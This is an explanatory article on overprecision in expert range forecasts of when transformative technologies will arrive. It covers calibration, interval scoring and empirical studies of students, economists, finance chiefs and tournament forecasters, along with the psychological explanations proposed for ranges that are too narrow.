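# Overprecision in expert forecasts of when transformative technologies will arrive

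## What does it mean for a forecast to be too precise?

Overprecision is the tendency to be too sure that one's estimate is close to the truth. It shows up when people answer a question with a range. An engineer who gives an 80% chance that a bridge will cost between $40 million and $50 million should be right about eight times in ten over many such forecasts. People are usually right much less often because their ranges are too narrow.

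Overprecision matters for technologies that could change whole economies because planning for them relies heavily on expert estimates. Researchers survey AI specialists about when machines will match human workers. Physicists and cryptographers estimate when quantum computers will break the encryption that now protects bank transfers and state secrets, and others estimate what it costs to make a new technology safe. The range in such a forecast may be too narrow, or the whole range may be centered on the wrong date or cost. These two errors can look similar, but they need different corrections.

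### Percentiles, ranges and hit rates

A forecast of when something will happen is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100% probability among the years in which the event might happen, and may reserve some for "never". If her 10th percentile for a technology is 2032, she sees a 10% chance that it arrives by then. Her 50th percentile, the median, might be 2040, and her 90th 2060. Her 80% range is then 2032 to 2060, with a 10% chance left over at each end. (A 90% range would run from the 5th percentile to the 95th.) The range need not be symmetrical, and this one extends eight years before the median and twenty years after it, which is reasonable for something that people can delay far longer than they can hurry it. Cost forecasts work the same way, with dollars in place of years.

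Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges for the dates of ten events, and five of the dates fall inside their ranges. Her hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value, is 50%. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call a person calibrated if, over the long run, 80% of the statements to which she gives an 80% probability come true. The forecaster's 50% hit rate is well short of the 80% she stated. The widening factor is the number by which she would have to multiply the width of her ranges to reach the stated level. Gelman (2025), in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, puts it at roughly 1.5 for a typical person's 50% ranges.

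Ten ranges are a small sample, though. If the events are independent, a calibrated forecaster would get five or fewer hits about 3% of the time, so her result is fairly strong evidence of overprecision. Seven hits would be hardly any evidence, since a calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer about a third of the time. If a single recession delayed all ten events, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent cases would be.

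The choice of questions also affects how calibrated people appear. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) argues that researchers should not expect even rational people to be calibrated on every test. He says they should first work out how far rational answers would stray from calibration on a given test, and then compare people's actual answers with that benchmark. His argument covers questions with two possible answers, and he suggests that it extends to ranges.

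A good hit rate also doesn't make a forecast good. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated several weather forecasters over 10,000 occasions. One ignored the current weather and issued the same broad distribution every time. Another gave each forecast to one of three students, chosen at random. One student aimed too high, one aimed too low and one claimed too much uncertainty. Both forecasters looked almost perfectly calibrated on a standard check, the second because the students' mistakes cancelled out. The same could happen with a panel of technology experts that mixes enthusiasts and sceptics. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should aim for the most concentrated distribution that is still calibrated.

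### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, use a ten-question quiz to distinguish three meanings of "overconfidence". A student who thinks he got five answers right when he got three has overestimated his performance. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision, which includes giving too narrow a range, is being too certain that one's estimate is right. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, then as a group they were too sure, even if they had a low opinion of their own performance.

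A sceptic who is certain that a technology won't arrive before 2080 can be just as overprecise as an enthusiast who is certain it will arrive in 2030.

The three also follow different patterns. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision seldom reverses. In the experiments Moore and Healy review, 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. A study of overestimation is therefore poor evidence about ranges, and many studies use designs that cannot separate the two. In the most popular design, people answer a question such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then say how sure they are. Being too sure is both overestimation and overprecision. Questions with numerical answers and explicit ranges avoid this problem.

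### Width and bias

Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Peter, each give 80% ranges for when ten technologies will arrive. Every range extends five years either side of a central estimate. The table shows how many years earlier (−) or later (+) than that estimate each technology arrived.

| Forecaster | Actual date minus central estimate, in years |
|---|---|
| Ruth | −9, −7, −4, −2, −1, +1, +3, +6, +7, +11 |
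| Peter | −2, +1, +3, +4, +4, +6, +7, +8, +9, +12 |

Both have a hit rate of 50%. Two of Ruth's five misses are early and three are late. If she widens every range to eight years either side, eight of the ten dates fall inside, as they should. Shifting all her ranges by the same number of years instead would put at most six dates inside.

Each of Peter's misses is a technology that arrived after his range ended. This is bias, a tendency of central estimates to err in one direction. If he moved every range five years later, he would get eight hits without widening them. Widening his ranges to eight years on either side of the median would also produce eight hits, but the improved hit rate could mislead. His median would still be five years too early, both remaining misses would still be late arrivals, and each range would include several early years in which none of his technologies arrived.

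Real records are rarely this clean, because many forecasters are both biased and overprecise, and chance can look like bias. If an unbiased forecaster misses five times, all five misses will fall on the same side about one time in sixteen. With more data, analysts can plot where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that outcomes piled up at both ends of such a plot mean the distributions are too narrow, while a pile-up at one end means bias.

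### Scoring a range

If hit rates were all that counted, anyone could reach a high one by giving enormous ranges. The interval score closes that loophole by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range. For a range from *l* to *u* with a stated probability of 1 − α:

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true value, if it lies outside)

The interval score is the width of a range in years plus a penalty of 2/α points for each year by which the range misses, where α is the probability left outside the range. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each year of a miss adds ten points. A range of 2035 to 2045 scores 10 if the technology arrives in 2040 and 40 if it arrives in 2048, three years after the range ends. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to around 1970 and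 show that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the percentiles she actually believes.

Ruth's ten dates show why extremes do badly. The table keeps her central estimates and changes only the width.

| Width of each range | Hits out of ten | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 47 |
| 10 years (as stated) | 5 | 25 |
| 16 years | 8 | 20 |
| 100 years | 10 | 100 |

Widening all ten ranges by a year at each end adds 20 points to the total score and removes 10 for every date that still lies at least a year outside its range. Widening therefore lowers the score as long as more than two of the ten dates fall outside their ranges, and stops lowering it at a hit rate of 80%. The factor 2/α puts the minimum where the hit rate equals the stated probability, whatever that probability is.

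Peter's average score is 27. Widening his ranges to sixteen years lowers it to 21, while moving the original ranges five years later lowers it to 14. The hit rate is eight in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference. Bracher and colleagues also recommend splitting the penalty by direction. All of Peter's penalty comes from dates later than his ranges, while Ruth's comes from dates on both sides of hers.

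Ranges also have to be wider when the outcome is more uncertain. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% ranges for a simulated series, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three had hit rates within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. One method had the narrowest ranges on average, at 3.79 units against 4.00 for the next narrowest, but it scored worse (10.64 against 9.55) because its ranges shrank to a point when the uncertainty was greatest. A forecaster who gives every technology a ten-year range, whether its arrival seems near or distant, risks a similar mistake.

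### What one arrival date can and cannot show

Judging whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow requires many outcomes, and a given technology arrives only once. A calibrated forecaster expects one in five of her 80% ranges to miss, so a single miss doesn't show that she was overprecise. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of a statement that someone thinks is 70% likely to be true. The assessment may have been sound even if the statement proves false, but something is wrong if only 25 of 10,000 independent statements given that probability prove true.

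A single arrival date is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is overprecise. Suppose she is equally likely to be calibrated, with ranges that contain the true date 80% of the time, or overprecise, with ranges that contain it 50% of the time. A miss raises the chance that she is overprecise from 50% to about 71%, and a hit lowers it to about 38%. Surveying hundreds of experts about the same technology hardly helps, since they all face the same outcome and may all miss together. And if a range runs to 2060, nobody can confirm that the technology arrived too late for it until 2060 has passed.

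People read too much into whether a single outcome falls inside a forecast range. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) told 248 participants about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would reach. One gave a 50% range of 4 to 7 km and the other a 90% range of 2 to 9 km, which can both describe the same distribution. The flood then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, outside the narrow range but within the wide one. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), participants gave the geologist with the wide range 6.06 on average and the one with the narrow range 3.17, although a 50% range should miss half the time. In another experiment, which gave no probabilities, 87% of participants thought before the outcome that the geologist with the narrower range used the more advanced models. An expert whose forecast can't be checked for decades can therefore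 gain credibility now by giving a narrow range, with little risk of being judged wrong for a long time.

The direct test isn't feasible for long-range forecasts, so evidence about them has to come from indirect tests, of which there are at least four.

The most obvious way to check whether experts' long-range forecasts are too precise is to look at their shorter ones. An expert who gives a range for 2045 can also give ranges for next year, and we can soon count how many of those contain the outcome. But short forecasts may be easier to calibrate. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters, who make daily predictions and soon learn the results, were quite well calibrated. Two statistical flu models that Bracher and colleagues examined even gave ranges that were too wide, with 80% ranges for the following week that contained 88% and 100% of the outcomes. Good calibration on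 short forecasts is therefore only mildly reassuring about an expert's long-range forecasts, though poor calibration is still a warning.

Past forecasts of similar technologies cover the right time scale. Decades ago, experts predicted technologies that have since arrived or failed to arrive, so we can count how often they were right. But someone has to decide which old technologies resemble the new one, and that choice can determine the result.

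Analysts can check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other before any outcome is known. Someone who sees a 30% chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2050, but only a 20% chance that they will be able to drive trucks by then, has made a mistake whatever happens. Analysts can also ask for the same distribution in two ways, first as the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, then as the chance of arrival by a fixed year. If the two methods give medians twenty years apart and each range is only ten years wide, at least one range leaves out much of what the person apparently believes. Passing such a test proves little, since consistent beliefs can still be far from the truth.

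The last test measures how much forecasters later change their minds. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that for someone who updates rationally, the expected movement of beliefs equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, they measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For example, the chance that two coin tosses both give heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. Half the time, the first coin shows tails and the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. Otherwise, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the reduction in uncertainty because none remains after both tosses.

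For dates, the matching rule is that squared revisions of the mean estimate should, on average, add up to the fall in the stated variance. Without a stated variance, no series of revisions is too large to be rational. If an expert's distribution has a standard deviation of five years, its variance is 25, so her squared revisions up to the day of arrival should add up to 25 on average. A single eight-year revision contributes 64. One such jump may be bad luck, but if jumps like this keep happening across a field, either the original ranges were too narrow or the experts are overreacting to news. The test alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Augenblick and Rabin applied the yes-or-no version to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Successive surveys of experts need extra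 care because different people may answer each time and the published figure is often a median, to which the rule does not strictly apply.

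## How often do experts' ranges contain the answer?

Psychologists have mostly measured overprecision with questions whose answers they already know. A researcher can put forty such questions to a hundred people in an afternoon and score every range the same day, but estimating an existing number isn't quite forecasting. Studies of economists, finance chiefs and other professionals do test forecasts, though seldom more than two years ahead.

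### Almanac questions

Alpert and Raiffa (2013), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (first published in 1982), describe experiments that shaped much of the later work. They asked people, mostly students, to estimate percentiles for quantities they were unlikely to know, such as the number of eggs the United States produces in a year. Each person's answers gave two ranges per question. The range from the 25th percentile to the 75th should contain the true value half the time, and the range from the 1st to the 99th should miss it only one time in fifty.

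Before any training, people's 50% ranges contained about 34% of the true values. Their 98% ranges should have missed 2% but missed about 34%, and in an earlier round the 98% ranges had missed 46%. Alpert and Raiffa tried stronger wording on other groups, but it made little difference. People asked for ranges with only a 0.2% chance of a miss still missed 40% of the time, and people asked for "astonishingly" low and high values missed 38% of the time. They apparently made little distinction between a very unlikely value and an almost impossible one.

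Alpert and Raiffa then showed people how their ranges had done, explained the general pattern and gave them new questions. The middle-half ranges now contained the answer 44% of the time, up from 34% and fairly close to the expected 50%. The 98% ranges missed the answer 19% of the time, down from 34% but still almost ten times the expected 2%.

The extremes of a distribution need more correction than the middle. If errors followed a bell curve, the untrained group's middle-half ranges would have needed to be about 1.5 times as wide, and their 98% ranges about 2.4 times as wide. Similarly, in the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed in 1976, 20 to 50% of true values fell outside 98% ranges. Planning around the small chance that a technology arrives very early therefore relies on the part of the distribution that people judge worst.

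### What expertise changes

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) tested whether knowing a subject helps people give ranges that contain the answer. They gave 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals, many of them at companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, and to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions concerned the IT industry and half concerned the university, so each group acted as experts on one half and novices on the other. The professionals were also older and more often male, so comparing the groups on one subject alone could have reflected those differences rather than expertise. Everyone gave 90% ranges, and the instructions told them to expect about four misses in 40.

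Both groups' ranges missed the answer more than half the time. On questions that asked for a percentage, such as the share of students who came from San Diego, the experts' ranges contained the answer 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts did know more, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate. But their ranges were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If someone's typical error and the width of their ranges both halve, they will miss exactly as often as before.

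On questions that asked for a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates, the experts had a hit rate of 43%, against 36% for the novices, and their ranges were not reliably narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this exception comes from the size of the numbers. The IT quantities averaged more than 27 billion, against about 12,000 for the university ones, and the students' ranges were much too narrow for such large numbers. Even if the experts' advantage is real, it is seven percentage points, and they were still 47 points short of 90%.

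These experts knew their subject but didn't estimate such quantities as part of their work. An AI researcher who gives a date for the automation of all jobs is in a similar position. People who regularly make such estimates have a mixed record, judging by earlier studies McKenzie and colleagues review. Russo and Schoemaker asked professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management for 90% and 95% ranges in their own fields, and these typically had hit rates of 40 to 60%. Önkal and colleagues compared professional and amateur forecasters of exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The professionals made better point forecasts, but both groups' 90% ranges had hit rates between 40% and 56%.

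Auditors did far better when Tomassini and colleagues asked them about account balances in financial statements. Their 98% ranges contained 93% of the true values, and their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. But the researchers trained them in detail, let them revise their answers, and did not test novices for comparison, so it is hard to know how much their auditing experience helped.

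People who rely on experts seem to overestimate how often the experts' ranges contain the answer. In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues described the task to 136 other students and asked them to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with better midpoints. But they also expected the experts' 90% ranges to contain the answer 75% of the time, when the actual figure was 44%. For novices they expected 48%, much closer to the actual 41%. It is therefore a mistake to discount an amateur's range but take an expert's nearly at face value, because expertise is a good reason to trust the middle of a range more but a poor reason to trust its width.

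### Economists

Professional economic forecasters have advantages that the IT professionals lacked. They repeatedly make the same kinds of forecast and learn the results within a year or two. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and is now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also asks them for probabilities. Its form divides the possible values of a quantity such as economic growth into bins (below 0%, 0 to 1%, 1 to 2% and so on), and each forecaster spreads 100% of probability over them.

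Campbell and Moore, in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), analyzed 16,559 of these forecasts. They measured a forecaster's confidence as the probability she gave to the range she thought most likely, and counted her as correct if the actual figure fell in that range. Suppose an economist gives a 15% chance to growth of 1 to 2%, 55% to 2 to 3%, and 30% to 3 to 4%. Her confidence is 55%, and if growth turns out to be 3.2%, she is counted as wrong.

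On average, the forecasters were 53% confident and right 23% of the time. The Irish Times reported that those who put all their probability in a single bin were right only about two-thirds of the time. More experienced forecasters were right more often but also more confident, so they were about as overconfident as the less experienced ones. The pattern was similar among the IT professionals.

Bias doesn't seem to be the main cause. The forecasts showed little sign of optimism, according to a summary of the research, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024). Campbell and Moore guarded against chance patterns by exploring one half of the data and giving priority to results that held up in the other half.

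In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and two colleagues reached a more favorable view of the same survey. They fitted a smooth distribution to each forecaster's bins for growth and inflation between 1982 and 2022, then divided each squared forecast error by the variance of the forecaster's distribution. For calibrated forecasters, this ratio should average one. If a forecaster's standard deviation is one percentage point but her squared errors average four, her typical error is about two points, and her distributions should be twice as wide.

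Forecasters' overprecision depended on how far ahead they were looking. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the average ratio was between two and four for both growth and inflation. The ratio uses squares, so the forecasters' distributions should have been roughly 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio fell below one, meaning the forecasters were slightly more accurate than they thought.

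The long-range estimates are imprecise, though. For growth, the ratio was clearly above one only at seven and eight quarters ahead. For inflation, the margin of error included one at every horizon, so the data don't rule out good calibration. Del Negro found the same general pattern when he left out the COVID-19 period, but the size of the long-range ratio depended on which years he included and how he turned the bins into a distribution.

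The two analyses are partly at odds. If economists are underconfident at short range and only moderately overconfident at long range, it is surprising that their favored bins do so badly on average. Differences in method explain some of the discrepancy. Campbell and Moore scored 3.2% growth as a miss for someone who favored 2 to 3%, while a squared-error measure barely penalizes a miss that small. The studies also cover different years, and Del Negro looked at only two quantities. Both support the conclusion that economists are too sure of their forecasts overall, but only Del Negro's analysis shows that the problem is at the longest horizons the survey covers.

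Even if forecasters' ranges are too narrow on average, they might still know when to be less sure. Del Negro tested this in a second post, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024). If one forecaster's standard deviation is 50% larger than another's, her errors should also be about 50% larger, and the same should hold when one person becomes more uncertain over time. The data were consistent with this for growth forecasts of three quarters ahead or less. Beyond five quarters, he found no relationship between forecasters' stated uncertainty about growth and the size of their errors. For inflation, he found a weak relationship at long range.

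Forecasters in the survey differed widely in their confidence. The most confident usually had standard deviations below one percentage point for next year's growth, while the least confident often had standard deviations above two. At long range, the less confident group did not make larger errors. A wide range may reflect a forecaster's habits as much as the difficulty of the question, which is a problem for anyone choosing among experts by the width of their ranges.

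Forecasts of twenty years ahead may be even worse, but economic data that stop at two years can't establish that. Growth forecasts get easier near the end of the year because many of the relevant figures have already been published. Experts on a distant technology may never have had a similar short-range period in which to learn good calibration.

### Finance chiefs, physicists and epidemiologists

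Company finance chiefs gave some of the narrowest ranges on record. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), used a quarterly survey that asked them to forecast the following year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each finance chief gave an 80% range, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below the low value and a one-in-ten chance that it would exceed the high value. Over ten years and more than 13,300 forecasts, the ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time.

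The number of forecasts overstates how much evidence there is, because ten years of quarterly surveys provide only about forty outcomes, and the one-year periods overlap. The decade also included the 2008 crash, which would have fallen outside many calibrated forecasters' ranges too. The result is still hard to attribute to bad luck alone, because share prices had swung widely for as long as records existed, and the finance chiefs could have looked up by how much. However, their expertise is more in their own companies than in the stock market.

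Financial analysts show a similar tendency. Ning Du and David Budescu studied more than 200,000 annual earnings forecasts by over 6,000 analysts and found strong and persistent overconfidence, according to Fordham University's *How over confident are financial analysts*. Budescu cautions that some fields have more irreducible uncertainty than others, and says weather is much easier to forecast one to three days ahead.

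Even physicists have underestimated their uncertainty, though they calculate it and publish it for rivals to check. Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), compared historical measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more accurate values and found that the reported error bars had consistently been too small.

Physicists' error bars help explain how this can happen to careful people. One part of an error bar comes from the scatter among repeated readings, and it shrinks with more readings. The other part allows for systematic errors, such as a faulty instrument that shifts every reading in the same direction. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal those errors, so the physicist has to judge how large they might be. A technology forecast that extrapolates a trend has the same two kinds of uncertainty. The forecaster can easily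 calculate the scatter of past data around the trend line, but has to judge the chance that the trend itself will break.

Epidemiologists and other experts faced a much less familiar problem in 2020. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes a survey in which they and non-experts gave 75% ranges for four outcomes by the end of that year. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' ranges. Non-experts were less accurate and more overconfident, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. Unlike in the experiment with IT professionals, expertise went with better calibration.

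The pandemic survey also shows how hard it is to tell whether ranges are too narrow or biased in one direction when every answer concerns the same event. Infections and deaths were far higher than most of the experts predicted, which could mean that experts on epidemics are too optimistic or that their ranges are too narrow. But the 2014 Ebola outbreak was less severe than experts had predicted. Shifting the ranges upward would have made those forecasts worse, while widening them would have helped in both cases.

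### A tournament with good calibration

The best-known exception comes from a forecasting competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers over three years. (Don Moore also co-wrote the study of economists, so the contrast isn't between researchers who disagree about overprecision.) The 344 questions concerned events such as whether a particular cardinal would become pope. Forecasters gave a probability for each possible outcome and could change it as often as they liked until the question closed.

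Forecasters gave their favored outcome an average probability of 65.4%, and it happened 63.3% of the time. They were therefore overconfident by about two percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 3%. Confidence and accuracy rose together as each question neared its end. The researchers compare this calibration to that of meteorologists.

Several features of the tournament encouraged good calibration. Forecasters knew that a scoring rule would reward honest probabilities, received regular scores, and could see their rank on a leaderboard. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, and to watch for overconfidence.

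| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, and the effect lasted through the year. But even people with no training and no team were overconfident by only about four points, so most of the good calibration must have come from something all four groups shared. Possible explanations include the scores, the incentives, and the kind of person who volunteers to spend hours a week on forecasting. Experience is a less likely explanation, because people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first. Forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question also did not do reliably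 better on it.

The form of the questions probably matters as well. Moore and colleagues cite a review that estimated overconfidence at about 9% in earlier research on questions with set answers to choose from, far below the gap of 40 points or more that is common with 90% ranges. That 9% is the fair comparison for the tournament's two points, which are still a clear improvement. But they don't show that the same people would have given good 90% ranges for a date or a price.

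Even these forecasters were overconfident when they were most certain. About 8% of their forecasts expressed complete certainty, and those came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts at 95% were better calibrated and came true 90% of the time. Very confident forecasts were least reliable when people made them soon after a question opened, when the outcome was furthest away.

The tournament is good evidence that overprecision can be reduced, but the conditions that reduced it are mostly missing from long-range technology forecasts. Tournament questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and most had to be answerable within a year.

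### The hit rates compared

The table lists results with both a stated confidence and a hit rate. In some rows, people constructed the ranges themselves. For the economists and the tournament forecasters, the figures refer to the single bin or outcome that each person thought most likely, so their gaps between confidence and hit rate aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Study | People | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
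|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, before feedback | Mostly students | 50% | 34% |
| | | 98% | 66% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, after feedback | Mostly students | 50% | 44% |
| | | 98% | 81% |
| McKenzie and colleagues, percentages | Experts | 90% | 44% |
| | Novices | 90% | 41% |
| McKenzie and colleagues, quantities | Experts | 90% | 43% |
| | Novices | 90% | 36% |
| Campbell and Moore | Professional economic forecasters | 53% (favored bin) | 23% |
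| Ben-David, Graham and Harvey | Finance chiefs | 80% | 36% |
| *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* | Experts | 75% | Under 50% |
| Moore and colleagues | Tournament forecasters | 65.4% (favored outcome) | 63.3% |

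## Why are the ranges too narrow, and is the finding partly an artefact?

The gap between confidence and accuracy is much larger when people produce a range than when they choose among set answers, so part of the gap may come from how researchers ask the question. If people are too sure about when a technology will arrive, their ranges need widening. But if the gap comes mostly from how people respond to range questions, their beliefs may be better than their ranges suggest, and widening the ranges enough to close the whole gap would overcorrect.

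### Anchoring on a best guess

One popular explanation is that people start from a best guess and adjust too little in each direction. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, quote an imagined attempt to estimate how many foreign cars the United States imported in 1968. The person reasons that there were 180 million people and one car for every three, so 60 million cars. A car lasts ten years, which makes 6 million new cars a year, or perhaps 9 million because the number is growing. Foreign cars have 10% of the market, so imports were about 900,000. To get a 98% range, the person adds and subtracts "a few hundred thousand", giving 600,000 to 1.2 million.

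That range does not account for errors in the guesses behind the estimate. If cars per person, car lifetime, growth and the foreign share are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, independently, the estimate will typically be off by a factor of about 2.25. Even a range with a two-in-three chance of containing the true value would then run from 400,000 to 2 million.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the anchoring explanation in 1974. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below the number it showed, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10, and 45 when it showed 65. Arbitrary numbers can shift a best guess, but participants in this experiment didn't give ranges.

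Block and Harper tested whether anchoring also makes ranges too narrow. Among 120 people who gave 90% ranges for unfamiliar quantities, those who simply gave a range had a hit rate of 34.5%. Those who first wrote down a best guess gave wider ranges and had a hit rate of 43.8%. Those who kept a guess in mind without writing it down did about as well as the first group (35.0%). If anchoring on an unspoken guess made ranges too narrow, writing the guess down shouldn't have helped, and might have made matters worse. In other experiments, people who saw another person's guess gave estimates closer to it, but their ranges missed about as often as those of people who saw no guess. Anchoring therefore seems to explain errors in the middle of a range better than errors in its width.

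Writing down a guess may make people notice how little they know. People who had just written their own guess rated their ability to estimate the quantity at 3.5 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.3 for people without a guess and 5.1 for people who had seen someone else's. An expert who reads a published forecast before giving her own may similarly feel surer than she should.

### A handful of remembered cases

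Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, propose that people treat the few examples they remember as if those showed the full spread of possibilities. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) gives the example of someone who doesn't know the population of Burma. She recalls the populations of four other Asian countries and, for a 50% range, takes the values that cut off the bottom and top quarters of those four.

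She handles her examples correctly, but four examples usually lie closer together than the full set of countries does. If populations followed a bell curve, this alone would lower her hit rate from 50% to 39%. The middle of her sample will also usually differ from the middle of the full set, which lowers the rate further, to 34%. Alpert and Raiffa's untrained participants also had a hit rate of 34% for their 50% ranges, though that may be a coincidence.

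A simple formula shows how quickly the problem grows for wide ranges. Suppose someone remembers *n* cases and uses the lowest and highest as her bounds. A new case from the same set is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, and two of those places lie outside her range. Therefore:

hit rate = (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

Ranges based on three remembered cases contain the answer 50% of the time, and ranges based on seven contain it 75% of the time. A forecaster would need nine cases for a true 80% range and nineteen for a true 90% range. Hansson and colleagues simulated the process with data on 188 countries. With three remembered countries from the right continent, ranges that were supposed to be certain to contain the answer did so about half the time.

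The same few examples are much more useful when someone else supplies the range. If she is asked for the chance that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, she can count how many of her four countries have populations in that range. If one does, she answers 25%. This estimate is crude, but about as likely to be too high as too low. When she builds the range herself, she fits it to the examples she happened to remember, so she can't use them to judge how often it will miss.

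To test this, Hansson and colleagues asked 20 students for 50%, 75% and 100% ranges for countries' populations. Another 20 students judged how likely those ranges were to contain the answer. The judges were overconfident by about ten percentage points, significantly less than the students who had produced the ranges. When the judges then produced their own ranges, they were about as overconfident as the first group. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two further experiments in which the overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged ranges instead of producing them.

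The IT professionals in the earlier experiment hardly did better than novices, although experts know more cases and so should do better if small samples are the problem. Limits on short-term memory could explain this, because someone who knows fifty relevant cases may still think of only four when she gives a range. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) ran four experiments on how people make best guesses. A model in which people recall a few cases at a time predicted the answers better than one in which they had learned the whole distribution.

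### The wish to be informative

Forecasters may also give narrow ranges because they are trying to be helpful. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argue that people trade accuracy against informativeness. They showed participants two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, one of 140 to 150 and one of 50 to 300, and told them that the correct number was 159. About 90% preferred the narrow estimate, although only the wide one contained the answer. This preference is often sensible, because a range can be so wide that it is almost certain to be right but useless for planning.

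The conflict between giving a safe answer and giving an informative one is worst for people who know little. Someone with reasonable knowledge can find an answer that is both fairly safe and fairly informative, but someone with little knowledge has to give up one or the other. When Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers, those with little knowledge often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified. Letting them answer "don't know" gave them an alternative.

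If people narrow their ranges to be useful, they shouldn't fully believe them, and there is some evidence that they don't. When researchers asked people for ten 90% ranges and then asked how many contained the correct answer, the average reply was about six. If the real number was between four and five, as in many studies of 90% ranges, then people expected about two-thirds of the shortfall from nine, and only a third came from overestimating their own accuracy.

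### One range, several ways of asking

Researchers can ask for an 80% range directly, or they can ask separately for a value that the answer has a 90% chance of exceeding and a value that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared the two methods in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*.

In another, earlier comparison, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the 10th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as the future value of the Dow Jones share index. They gave another group the typical answers and asked for the odds that the true value lay beyond them. The widening factor in the table assumes that errors follow a bell curve around the middle of the range.

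| Study | How people answered | Stated probability | Hit rate | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soll and Klayman | One question for the whole range | 80% | 39% | 2.5 |
| | A separate question for each end | 80% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Tversky and Kahneman | A separate percentile for each end | 80% | 52% | 1.8 |
| | Judged the odds for values they received | 32% | 48% | 0.6 |

In Soll and Klayman's comparison, asking about each end of the range separately removed more than half of the extra widening. The sampling explanation fits this result if people recall new examples for each question. The informativeness explanation also fits, because a lower bound of 60 million is no more informative than one of 50 million when it answers a separate question. Tversky and Kahneman found that their last group was actually underconfident. They suggested that its members started from even odds and adjusted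 too little.

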